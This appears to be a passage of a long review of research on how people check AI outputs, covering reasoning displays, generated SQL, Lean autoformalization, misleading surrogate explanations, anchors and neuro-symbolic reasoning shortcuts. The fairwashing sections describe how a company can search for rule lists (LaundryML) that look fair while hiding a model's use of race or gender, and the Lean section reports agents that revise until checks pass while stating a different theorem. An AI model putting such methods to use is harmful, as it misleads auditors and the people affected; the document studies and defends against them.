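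The program's notation may also have put it at a disadvantage. Only 57 per cent of its users rated its step-by-step presentation neutral or positive, compared with 97 per cent for the graph. The researchers suggest that code took extra effort for people who weren't used to it.

They also conclude that interactive displays encourage more appropriate reliance. But the students were looking for errors in solutions that were nearly all wrong, and did not have to decide whether to use an answer. Someone working with a model that is usually right would have less reason to check each step, and false alarms would waste more of their time.

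### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used a more even mix of right and wrong solutions. They compared six text formats, none of them a program or a graph:

- **Direct answer:** the model's response when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.
- **Step by step:** ordinary prose reasoning.
- **Repeated attempts:** several solutions and a majority vote on the answer.
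- **Plan first:** a plan, then the steps that carry it out.
- **Subquestions:** smaller questions answered in order.
- **Template:** a general method for this type of problem, applied to the case.

The problems involved arithmetic, logic, or combining several facts to answer a question, and GPT-5 wrote all the solutions. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model solved correctly in every format. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions.

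Fifty people each worked on three problems and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning on one problem, looked for errors in another and rated their trust on the third.

| Format | Wrong solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Faulty step identified | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 people |
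| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 people |
| Repeated attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 people |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 people |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 people |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 people |

The remaining five people saw no difference in helpfulness. A solution counted as flagged if the person picked a faulty step or answered "I cannot determine". The figures for identifying the faulty step cover only people who picked a step.

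People flagged 92 to 96 per cent of the wrong solutions in every format, so format hardly affected whether they noticed an error. It had more effect on whether they could locate the error. They did this most often with step-by-step prose, which also led to the fewest false alarms. People rated it the easiest format to understand (4.12 out of 5) and the one they would rely on most (4.04). More people chose the plan-first format as the most helpful, even though they found the faulty step in it much less often.

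Added structure also did not reliably make the reasoning clearer. When asked where the approach changed, 60 per cent of people picked a step in the plan-first format and 64 per cent in the template format, compared with 58 per cent for step-by-step prose. In every format, people agreed little about which step mattered most.

Lim and colleagues conclude that preferred formats risk more false alarms, but the evidence for this is weak. They report no significance test, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .24 for the largest gap, between 2 of 26 and 5 of 24. The evidence is stronger that step-by-step prose and the plan-first format differ in how often people find the faulty step. The same test gives a p-value of about .004 for that difference, though without correction for the number of possible comparisons.

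The formats were also not tested equally, because only the subquestion and template formats had planted errors in the factual questions. People saw the same problem six times, so they may have spotted some errors by comparing solutions, which might explain why they noticed nearly all the errors.

Both experiments show that a display can affect how well people locate a mistake more than how well they notice one. In the earlier study, the graph group outscored the plain-prose group by 19 points at identifying the faulty step and by 12 points at judging solutions. In both, people's preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them most. Students in the earlier study most wanted to study mathematics with interactive prose, although the graph group scored highest.

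The two experiments seem to conflict over plain prose, but one compared it with plans and subquestions, which give people more text to read, and the other with a graph and a program, which show where each number came from. Both results are consistent with structure helping only when it makes a step easier to check, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Programs that run and programs that only describe

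A language model wrote the program that Zhou and colleagues' students read by rewriting an existing solution as lines that looked like code. No computer ran it. Such a display can give the value of `baked = 12 * 8` as 86 instead of 96, then use 86 in later steps. The program can also be correct when the answer is wrong. If the bakery program correctly halved `after_morning` but the answer above it was still 18, a reader who checked only the program might approve 18 even though the program did not produce it.

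Program of Thoughts inspired the display. In this method, a language model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer, so the answer is guaranteed to come from the program. Prose reasoning has no such guarantee, and Lim and colleagues cite evidence that it can leave out factors that determined the model's prediction.

Running the program prevents arithmetic mistakes but does not remove the planted error, so the bakery program would return 18 every time. The program also does not show why the model chose to halve `baked`.

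### Finding errors in generated database queries

Programs that are run to produce an answer are already common in office work. Many tools now let people type a question in English, which a language model translates into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database runs the same query that appears on the screen, so people can inspect exactly how the answer was computed.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which displayed its query and let them edit it. The other ten wrote their own queries.

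The tool's users took 31 per cent less time per question than those who wrote their own (p = .03), but got 46 per cent right, compared with 64 per cent (p = .08). The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 and 4.2. The accuracy gap is uncertain, and part of it came from one person whose tool timed out on 11 questions. Without that person, the tool's users got 50 per cent right.

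More than half of the tool users' wrong answers (34 of 65) came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. In simplified form, four of the ten tool users submitted the first of these queries when they needed the second:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE 'Adam%'
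```

The percent sign matches any characters, so the first query also counts people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returns 39 instead of 21. The query was short, accurately showed how the answer was computed, and was readable to everyone in the study, but 39 does not look like a wrong answer.

People who wrote their own SQL also made this kind of mistake: 26 of their 43 errors were plausible wrong answers. The researchers didn't record the tool's first version of each query, so the study can't show how many of the tool's errors people caught. It also tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show what displaying the query contributed.

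Other studies have added explanations to the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues that compared step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot with editing the SQL directly. None of these aids significantly improved accuracy or speed. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), people rated explanations and examples as more useful for finding errors than for fixing them. One expert complained that the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong correction and no clues for checking it.

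Tools have done better when people can make corrections through the explanation itself. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets people correct a query by editing a plain-language description of its steps. The paper reports that the tool outperformed several earlier methods, including in a study with 24 people.

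*SQLucid* (2024) presents a tool that combines editable explanations with highlights linking words in the question to parts of the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that, in a 30-person study, accuracy was 85 per cent with SQLucid, compared with 67 and 56 per cent with two earlier tools. Participants' confidence was also higher, at 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.3 and 3.8. Because the tools differed in several ways, the result supports the combination but can't show which part helped.

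People also differ in how much checking they want to do themselves. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people debug queries. The participants trusted the language model but varied widely in how much of the work they gave it. Some withheld information to keep it in a limited role, such as a teaching assistant or a sounding board.

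### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

In mathematics, software can check the whole derivation. A proof in the programming language Lean consists of a formal statement and the steps that establish it, and a small program verifies every step. A reader who trusts that program doesn't need to check the steps, but still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

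This question now matters in practice because AI systems write many such proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. It warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone can draw conclusions from it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

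A committee of experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

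A much smaller slip can also change a statement's meaning. *Maestro* (2026) gives an example from a collection of university competition problems. The task was to prove that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain function f, but the Lean statement contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The sum defining f(1) grows without limit, and Lean gives such sums the value 0. The statement therefore meant that 0 is irrational. An AI system exposed the mistake by proving the statement false.

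Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into valid Lean that doesn't preserve their meaning. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the output of an agent based on GPT-5.2, but only 57.7 per cent of the output also passed when two language models checked its meaning. People reviewed the 67 statements that Lean accepted but the models rejected, and a majority of reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

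Lean's error messages were partly responsible. Showing them to agents raised the share of valid statements by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that failed the check of meaning. An agent that keeps revising until Lean reports no errors can end up stating a different theorem from the one intended.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their valid statements, but two AI models reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. They didn't review the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the tested models' full error rates are unknown.

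In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 AI-written statements with the research papers they came from and judged 473 of them faithful. Lean had accepted complete proofs for all 494, including the 21 not judged faithful.

Experts can disagree about whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. One textbook exercise in Zhang and colleagues' study says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the formal version but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The AI reviewers found two errors, confirmed by Lean, in statements that most of the human reviewers had accepted.

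In longer projects, a theorem's meaning depends on many definitions. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, cite a theorem that depends on 227 definitions and results, 14 of which a reviewer needs to read to judge its meaning. They also cite an OpenAI formalisation that omits the source paper's requirement that a shape be two-dimensional, as its documentation acknowledges. The best of six language models judged 82.7 per cent of the 197 test cases correctly, while rejecting every case would have scored 56 per cent.

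As with temporal logic, a concrete case can reveal what people miss when they read the formula. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal problem statements, each of which a human reviewer must approve. Contributors have still had to correct 291 that didn't express what their authors meant. AI systems help find these by trying to prove and disprove every statement in the collection, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often indicates a faulty statement.

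Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a sign that the statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly checked three false statements without finding the faults. It kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger changes to the proof. A person found the faults by constructing counterexamples.

Some tools are designed to reduce the reader's work. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes one that links each condition in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper and marks any condition that the paper doesn't state. An author can then compare the conditions with the paper one by one without reading the proof.

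In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) resolve ambiguous software requirements much as PICK does for temporal logic. They ask the programmer about a case where two formal versions of the requirement give different results, such as inserting an empty value into a list. They tested this only with a simulated programmer who always knew the answer.

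Even when a theorem is faithfully stated and validly proved in Lean, the mathematician's own argument may be unsound, because the Lean proof may take a different route. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) introduces a method for Euclid's geometry that splits a written proof into parts and formalises each one separately. A reader can then match each written step to the formal step that Lean checked.

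## Rule sets that hide what a model does

A rule set can match nearly all of a model's outputs while giving different reasons for them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) wrote such rule sets for a bail model that used race and gender, and showed them to law students. Most students who saw rules that left out race and gender trusted the model enough to deploy it, but almost nobody who saw the model itself did.

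### How a surrogate can leave out race

Suppose a bail model labels every defendant from group A as risky and every defendant from group B as not risky. The two groups live mostly in different parts of a city, so a surrogate can use the district instead and never mention the group:

| Defendants | Number | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, northern district | 490 | Risky | Risky |
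| Group A, southern district | 10 | Risky | Not risky |
| Group B, northern district | 10 | Not risky | Risky |
| Group B, southern district | 490 | Not risky | Not risky |

The model and its surrogate agree on 980 of 1,000 defendants, a fidelity of 98 per cent. If group and district always went together, fidelity would be 100 per cent and the surrogate would still give the wrong reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases can exist. Fidelity compares only outputs, so it can't show which facts produced them.

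A single fact rarely tracks race closely enough to replace it, but a rule set can combine several, such as whether someone owns a house, has children or went to college. A surrogate can also leave out race without replacing it if race seldom changes the model's output. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute the problem to correlated facts, but high fidelity is consistent with either explanation.

### What the law students saw

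The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts, with 37 facts about each. A defendant counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime. Forty-seven law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, first chose which facts a model should use or leave out. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

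Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules labels a black man as risky if he doesn't pay rent. The model was right about 83 per cent of the time. It was a readable rule set standing in for a neural network, so the researchers could show some students the model itself and find out whether they would accept it.

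In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three surrogates. They then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rule set shown | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
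| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, and 9.1 per cent is probably one student out of 11. The difference between the group that saw the model (9.1 per cent) and the 88 per cent group is still very unlikely to be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .001 if 88 per cent means eight students out of nine. The difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the facts students wanted raised trust further.

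The students' written reasons also focused mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning gave them nothing to check. Even a careful reader of the third surrogate would have found no sign of the rule about black men who don't pay rent.

The six remaining students could explore several explanations of the model, including ones that described its behaviour separately by race and gender. Only one of the six would have trusted the model. Letting people explore explanations in this way is a promising remedy, but six people is a very small sample, and a company that wanted to hide its model's behaviour could choose not to offer the option.

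### Searching for a rule list that looks fair

A surrogate that leaves out race hides a cause of unequal outcomes, but anyone who counted the outcomes would still notice the disparity. In the city example, the surrogate labels 98 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B as risky. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a surrogate can also hide unequal outcomes. Fairwashing means creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company facing complaints about its model shows the complainants a fairer surrogate as the explanation.

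Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are if-then rules applied in order until one fits. It gives each list a score, where lower is better:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get the favourable output. K is the number of rules, λ is a small penalty for each rule, and β is the weight given to unfairness relative to disagreement.

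Take two invented lists with five rules each, and let λ be 0.005:

| | Disagreement | Unfairness | Score if β = 0.1 | Score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful list | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.083 | 0.115 |
| Fairer-looking list | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.095 |

Raising β makes LaundryML select the fairer-looking list. LaundryML then excludes conditions that appeared in that list and searches again, which gives the company up to 50 lists to choose from for each setting.

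The researchers tried this mainly on random forests that predicted income, where the groups were men and women, and reoffending in Florida, where the groups were defined by race. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the model's unfairness. For income, the list's unfairness was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model, and its fidelity was 90.8 per cent. For reoffending, the list's unfairness was 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the model, but its fidelity was only 74.8 per cent. It contradicted the model for about one person in four, which makes it a poor disguise. In further tests on the income data, LaundryML also found usable lists for a neural network.

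An auditing tool that ranks facts by their influence placed gender second for the income model but last for the chosen list, so an auditor who examined only the list would have seen little reason for concern.

The program had even more freedom when explaining a single decision, because the list had to match the model only for the person who complained, while looking fair among similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women to whom the income model had given the unfavourable output. With β at 0.9, the program found a list for each woman that reproduced her result and showed no gap between men and women like her. The researchers didn't test whether people believed the lists.

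### High fidelity that fails for one group

A surrogate can hide unfairness in the same way when nobody intends it to. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a model on 950 of 1,000 loan applications, and all 50 disagreements fall in one group of 100 applicants:

| | Applicants | Agreements | Fidelity | Rejected by model | Rejected by surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 50 | 50% | 80 | 30 |
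| Everyone else | 900 | 900 | 100% | 270 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 350 | 300 |

Overall fidelity is 95 per cent, but within the group the surrogate matches the model only half the time. The model rejects 80 per cent of the group and 30 per cent of everyone else. The surrogate rejects 30 per cent of both, so it does not show the model's gap of 50 percentage points.

Ordinary software could produce this surrogate just by maximising fidelity. Suppose the tree has room for one more question. If one question would correct 50 cases in the group and another would correct 60 elsewhere, the software adds the second. The designer may not know that the group exists.

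A surrogate can most easily misdescribe how a model treats small groups. To erase a gap by changing only the group's outputs, the surrogate must disagree with the model on a share of cases equal to the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap. Here that is 10 per cent of 50 points, or 5 per cent. If the group made up 2 per cent of applicants, the surrogate could erase the same gap by disagreeing on 1 per cent of cases, which would leave its fidelity at 99 per cent.

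### How far detection succeeds

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a doctored surrogate usually still works on people it was not built for. They built surrogates for four datasets and four kinds of model, including deep neural networks. Their main results are for logistic regression surrogates, which add up weighted facts and are less clearly symbolic than rules, but they also used rule lists and decision trees.

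Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness still matched its decisions in more than 92 per cent of cases for income, 96 for bank marketing, 90 for credit default and 81 for reoffending. The balance between fidelity and unfairness was similar for new people. A surrogate that matched a neural network on 95 per cent of the income cases also matched three other types of model on 93 to 95 per cent, so a company could update its model and keep the same misleading explanation.

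Comparing fidelity between groups works better. In the loan example, fidelity is 50 per cent for one group and 100 per cent for the other. Shamsabadi et al. (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, based a method called FRAUD-Detect on this comparison. They found much larger differences between groups in deliberately fairwashed surrogates than in honestly built ones, and report that the method still works against an adversary who knows about it and tries to avoid detection.

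The comparison still can't prove intent. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that some difference between groups is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect, and that detection can't eliminate fairwashing. Figures for small groups are also noisy. A surrogate with a true fidelity of 95 per cent will match the model on 17 or fewer of 20 people about 8 per cent of the time. Someone relying on the surrogate may not care about intent, though, because 50 per cent fidelity misleads them whether or not it was deliberate.

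The auditor also needs data that has not been tampered with. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that give auditors a manipulated sample of cases. Statistical tests caught some of these attempts using only 10 per cent of a large collection of photographs, but detection gets harder as samples shrink. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

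### Anchors that logic can refute

Anchors, the if-then rules for single predictions, can mislead without anyone tampering with them, because the software tests them only on random samples, which may miss exceptions. To find these exceptions, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, wrote each model as a set of logical constraints and used a solver to search for any possible input that met the anchor's conditions but got a different output.

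In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor explaining this had four conditions, such as having no hair and giving no milk. A toad in the same dataset met all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired rule had six conditions, including having a tail and no legs, and held for every possible animal that the dataset's features could describe.

The main test covered five datasets. The models were boosted trees, not neural networks. Boosted trees add up the results of many small decision trees.

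| Predictions | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions in anchor | Average conditions in exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans going bad | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Reoffending, Florida | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Credit risk, Germany | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Rules without exceptions are more accurate but often much longer, which makes them somewhat harder to read. Finding them also takes far more computation as models grow, and Ignatiev and colleagues recommend their method for small and medium-sized models.

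The defence of anchors is that they were never claimed to hold in every case. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, requires only that an anchor's precision on a chosen distribution of cases be high with high probability, which leaves room for exceptions. The solver rejects an anchor for a single exception, even if that exception is a combination of facts that no real person has. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) answers that the anchors paper also says that changes to facts outside the anchor "do not matter", a claim that logic can test.

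Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested the weaker promise in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* by estimating the precision of anchors. They used small, simplified neural networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. For 300 cases per dataset, they estimated the share of all inputs meeting an anchor's conditions that got the same output as the original case. They then repeated the estimate using only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining facts.

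| Average precision, approximately | Reported by anchor software | All inputs | Inputs near the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Income | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Anchors did better near the original case, as the defence implies they should, but still fell well short of the reported figure. These counts weight every combination of facts equally, so they don't establish how anchors perform on realistic cases.

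An anchor can have an exception and still meet its precision target, but two other audits found that anchors sometimes miss the target. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested anchors for decision trees on cases distributed like the data and on evenly spread cases, and found them imprecise on both. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) drew its test cases from a statistical model of handwritten digits and found precision much lower than the anchor software's target of 0.95.

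Explanations of neural networks also do poorly on the stricter test. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), at most 25 per cent of the explanations from anchors and a similar method guaranteed the network's output.

The rule *if never married and no capital gain or loss, predict a low income* doesn't show which distribution it was tested on. *MAnchors* (2025) defines precision over altered versions of the case being explained. If a reader applies the rule to a very different person, the precision figure doesn't cover that prediction.

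### Wrong explanations for right advice

Correct advice can come with a wrong explanation, and people may learn from that explanation. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged six photographs alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct.

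The explanations were ordinary prose, not symbolic. The language model GPT-4o wrote up to three sentences about each building. For one group, the researchers had it write explanations that didn't match its answer, for example by justifying "Art Nouveau" with features typical of Art Deco. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy.

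| Average result | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while helped | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Correct afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

While the AI was helping, people did worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = .021). The advice was always right, so every mistake in the groups with AI came from someone rejecting correct advice. This is underreliance, although the paper takes it as a sign of overreliance.

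People learned incorrect links between features and styles. Those who had read incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only the advice (p = .046). They didn't do significantly worse than people who had read correct explanations (p = .104) or had no AI (p = .241).

Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and conclude that it also harmed people's later ability to do the task, but the evidence for that harm is weaker. In the final test, the difference between the two explanation groups had a p-value of .085, which they count as significant. People given incorrect explanations did not score significantly worse than people given advice alone (p = .356), and scores in these two groups fell by almost the same amount when the help stopped, 22.7 and 22.5 points. People given incorrect explanations may have missed what correct ones would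 have taught them, rather than ending up worse off than with no explanation.

The experiment suggests a risk for surrogates and anchors, which can also attach a wrong reason to a right output. A trainee loan officer who studied such rules might learn to look at the wrong facts. Nobody in this experiment learned from rules, so it is unknown whether fixed symbols would strengthen or weaken the effect.

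### Using the readable model itself

In a 2019 article that Lakkaraju and Bastani cite, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to avoid these problems by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. A court would then make its predictions with a rule list or a small decision tree, which would serve as its own explanation.

When the rules themselves make the decision, they can't differ from the model, as every surrogate in this section did. Fidelity is 100 per cent for every group, no anchor is necessary, and a forbidden fact can't influence the output without appearing in the rules. The bail experiment directly supports this approach, because almost all the students who saw the actual rule set refused to deploy it.

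The proposal works only if the model's owner cooperates, as Aïvodji and colleagues noted in 2019. A company that keeps its model secret could still publish one rule list and run another, so an outsider would have to check that the published list produces the real decisions.

A readable model can also be unfair without mentioning race. If the bail model in the city example used the district from the start, its rules would accurately describe how it made decisions, but it would still label 98 per cent of group A as risky. Readers would need figures on outcomes for each group as well as the rules. Mistakes can also be hard to spot when the rules are accurate descriptions of the model. The insulin adviser's wrong temperature threshold was fully visible, and people checking temporal logic formulas approved many that allowed the robot to lose.

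Whether readable models are less accurate than complex ones depends on the task. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that complex models typically perform better, but they don't compare their bail rules with a complex model. In Overcooked, a tree written by a language model mostly outperformed neural teammates.

The proposal is hardest to apply to images, because no short rule about individual pixels would make sense to a reader. A rule such as *if a pedestrian is ahead, brake* needs a neural network to detect the pedestrian, and the output labeled "pedestrian ahead" may depend on something else in the picture.

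## Driving models whose named concepts mean something else

Many systems that apply rules to images, which researchers call neuro-symbolic, make decisions in two steps. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the probability of each named concept, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and a readable rule turns the concepts into an action. A person can compare each concept with the road and correct any that are wrong, if the names mean what they appear to mean. But a network can learn to report a red light when there is a pedestrian, and the system can still choose the right action every time.

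### From picture to concepts to action

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses the rule *if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop; otherwise go*. For one image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system stops with probability 0.92.

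Unlike a surrogate, the rule makes the decision itself, but the network is the weak point. Designers usually write the rule in advance and train the network on images labelled only with the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If the system goes when it should have stopped, training raises the probability that there was some reason to stop, but the data don't indicate which one.

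### The swap that no driving test reveals

Suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round:

| In the scene | Network reports | System's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The system is right in all four situations, so more training images of the same kind would not remove the mistake. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases like this, where a model satisfies the rules and answers correctly using concepts that don't have their intended meanings.

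The swap becomes dangerous when a new rule treats the two concepts differently. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. During an emergency, if a pedestrian is on the road and there is no red light, the network reports only a red light and the ambulance drives on. If there is a red light but no pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian and the ambulance stops unnecessarily.

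A passenger could notice the swap in the second or third row of the table by comparing the report with the view through the windscreen. In the other two rows, the report is correct. An engineer who checked only that the car obeyed the rule would find no fault.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed how to count the possible shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The network can report any combination of concepts as any other combination that leads to the same action. Here, only one combination leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. Three lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them in three ways, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, one correct and 26 shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it can go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and there are 7⁷, or 823,543, possibilities. These counts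 assume that the network is flexible enough to learn any of these possibilities.

The problem therefore lies partly in the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, tracing shortcuts to symmetries such as an "or" that treats both of its concepts alike.

### What happened on real driving images

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labelled with whether it is safe to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. It has about 16,000 training images and 21 yes-or-no concepts, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). The images also come with concept labels, so researchers can check what a network has learned even if they withheld those labels during training.

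Marconato and colleagues took a system that is guaranteed to obey the driving rules and trained it in several ways. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of reported items that are present with the share of present items that the system reports. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for overusing a few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
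| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system trained only on actions chose actions better than the two trained with concept labels, but its concepts were much worse. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, so someone reading its explanations would see the same reason each time, even though the real reasons differed.

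Shortcuts explain only some of the missing points. Even with concept labels, the network scored only about 60, so the concepts are hard to detect in these images. Some labels were also poor, particularly for left turns, where many images lacked the concepts that would justify the turn.

These tests of networks had no human participants. BDD-OIA is also unsuitable for systematically testing the effects of changes in rules or scenes, so the benchmark's designers generated artificial driving scenes, including some with an ambulance that can cross red lights.

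### What the remedies cost

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA it raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts to rule out every shortcut. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, though many never occur on a road. Labelling a few typical examples of each concept takes less work, but Marconato and colleagues report in their 2025 overview that neither approach eliminated shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

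Training on several tasks at once can replace some of the labels. If the network has to satisfy both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule, it can no longer swap red lights and pedestrians, because the two now lead to different actions in an emergency. Three of the 26 shortcuts remain. In all three, the network misreports whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither rule. In a test with handwritten digits, Marconato and colleagues found that the method used in the same driving system scored 0 on concepts when it learned only to add pairs of digits, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them and 99.8 when it learned both. This approach requires finding a second task that separates the right concepts and collecting correct answers for it.

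Another option is to build a network that examines each object separately, so that it can't use one object as evidence for another. In the digit-addition task, between 83 and 100 per cent of ordinary networks learned a shortcut even though the training data included every pair of digits, but none of the networks that read each digit separately did. However, software must first divide a driving scene into objects, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

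If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts are ambiguous. A method called bears trains several networks to choose the right actions while learning different concepts. When a pedestrian appears, one network may report a pedestrian and another a red light. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which shows the user that neither name should be trusted. When all the networks detect a green light, its average probability stays high.

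A single network often can't represent this uncertainty, because many systems treat concepts as independent. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability of neither would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability that the car should stop would be only 0.75. An average over several networks can represent that exactly one of the two is present, which keeps the probability that the car should stop at 1.

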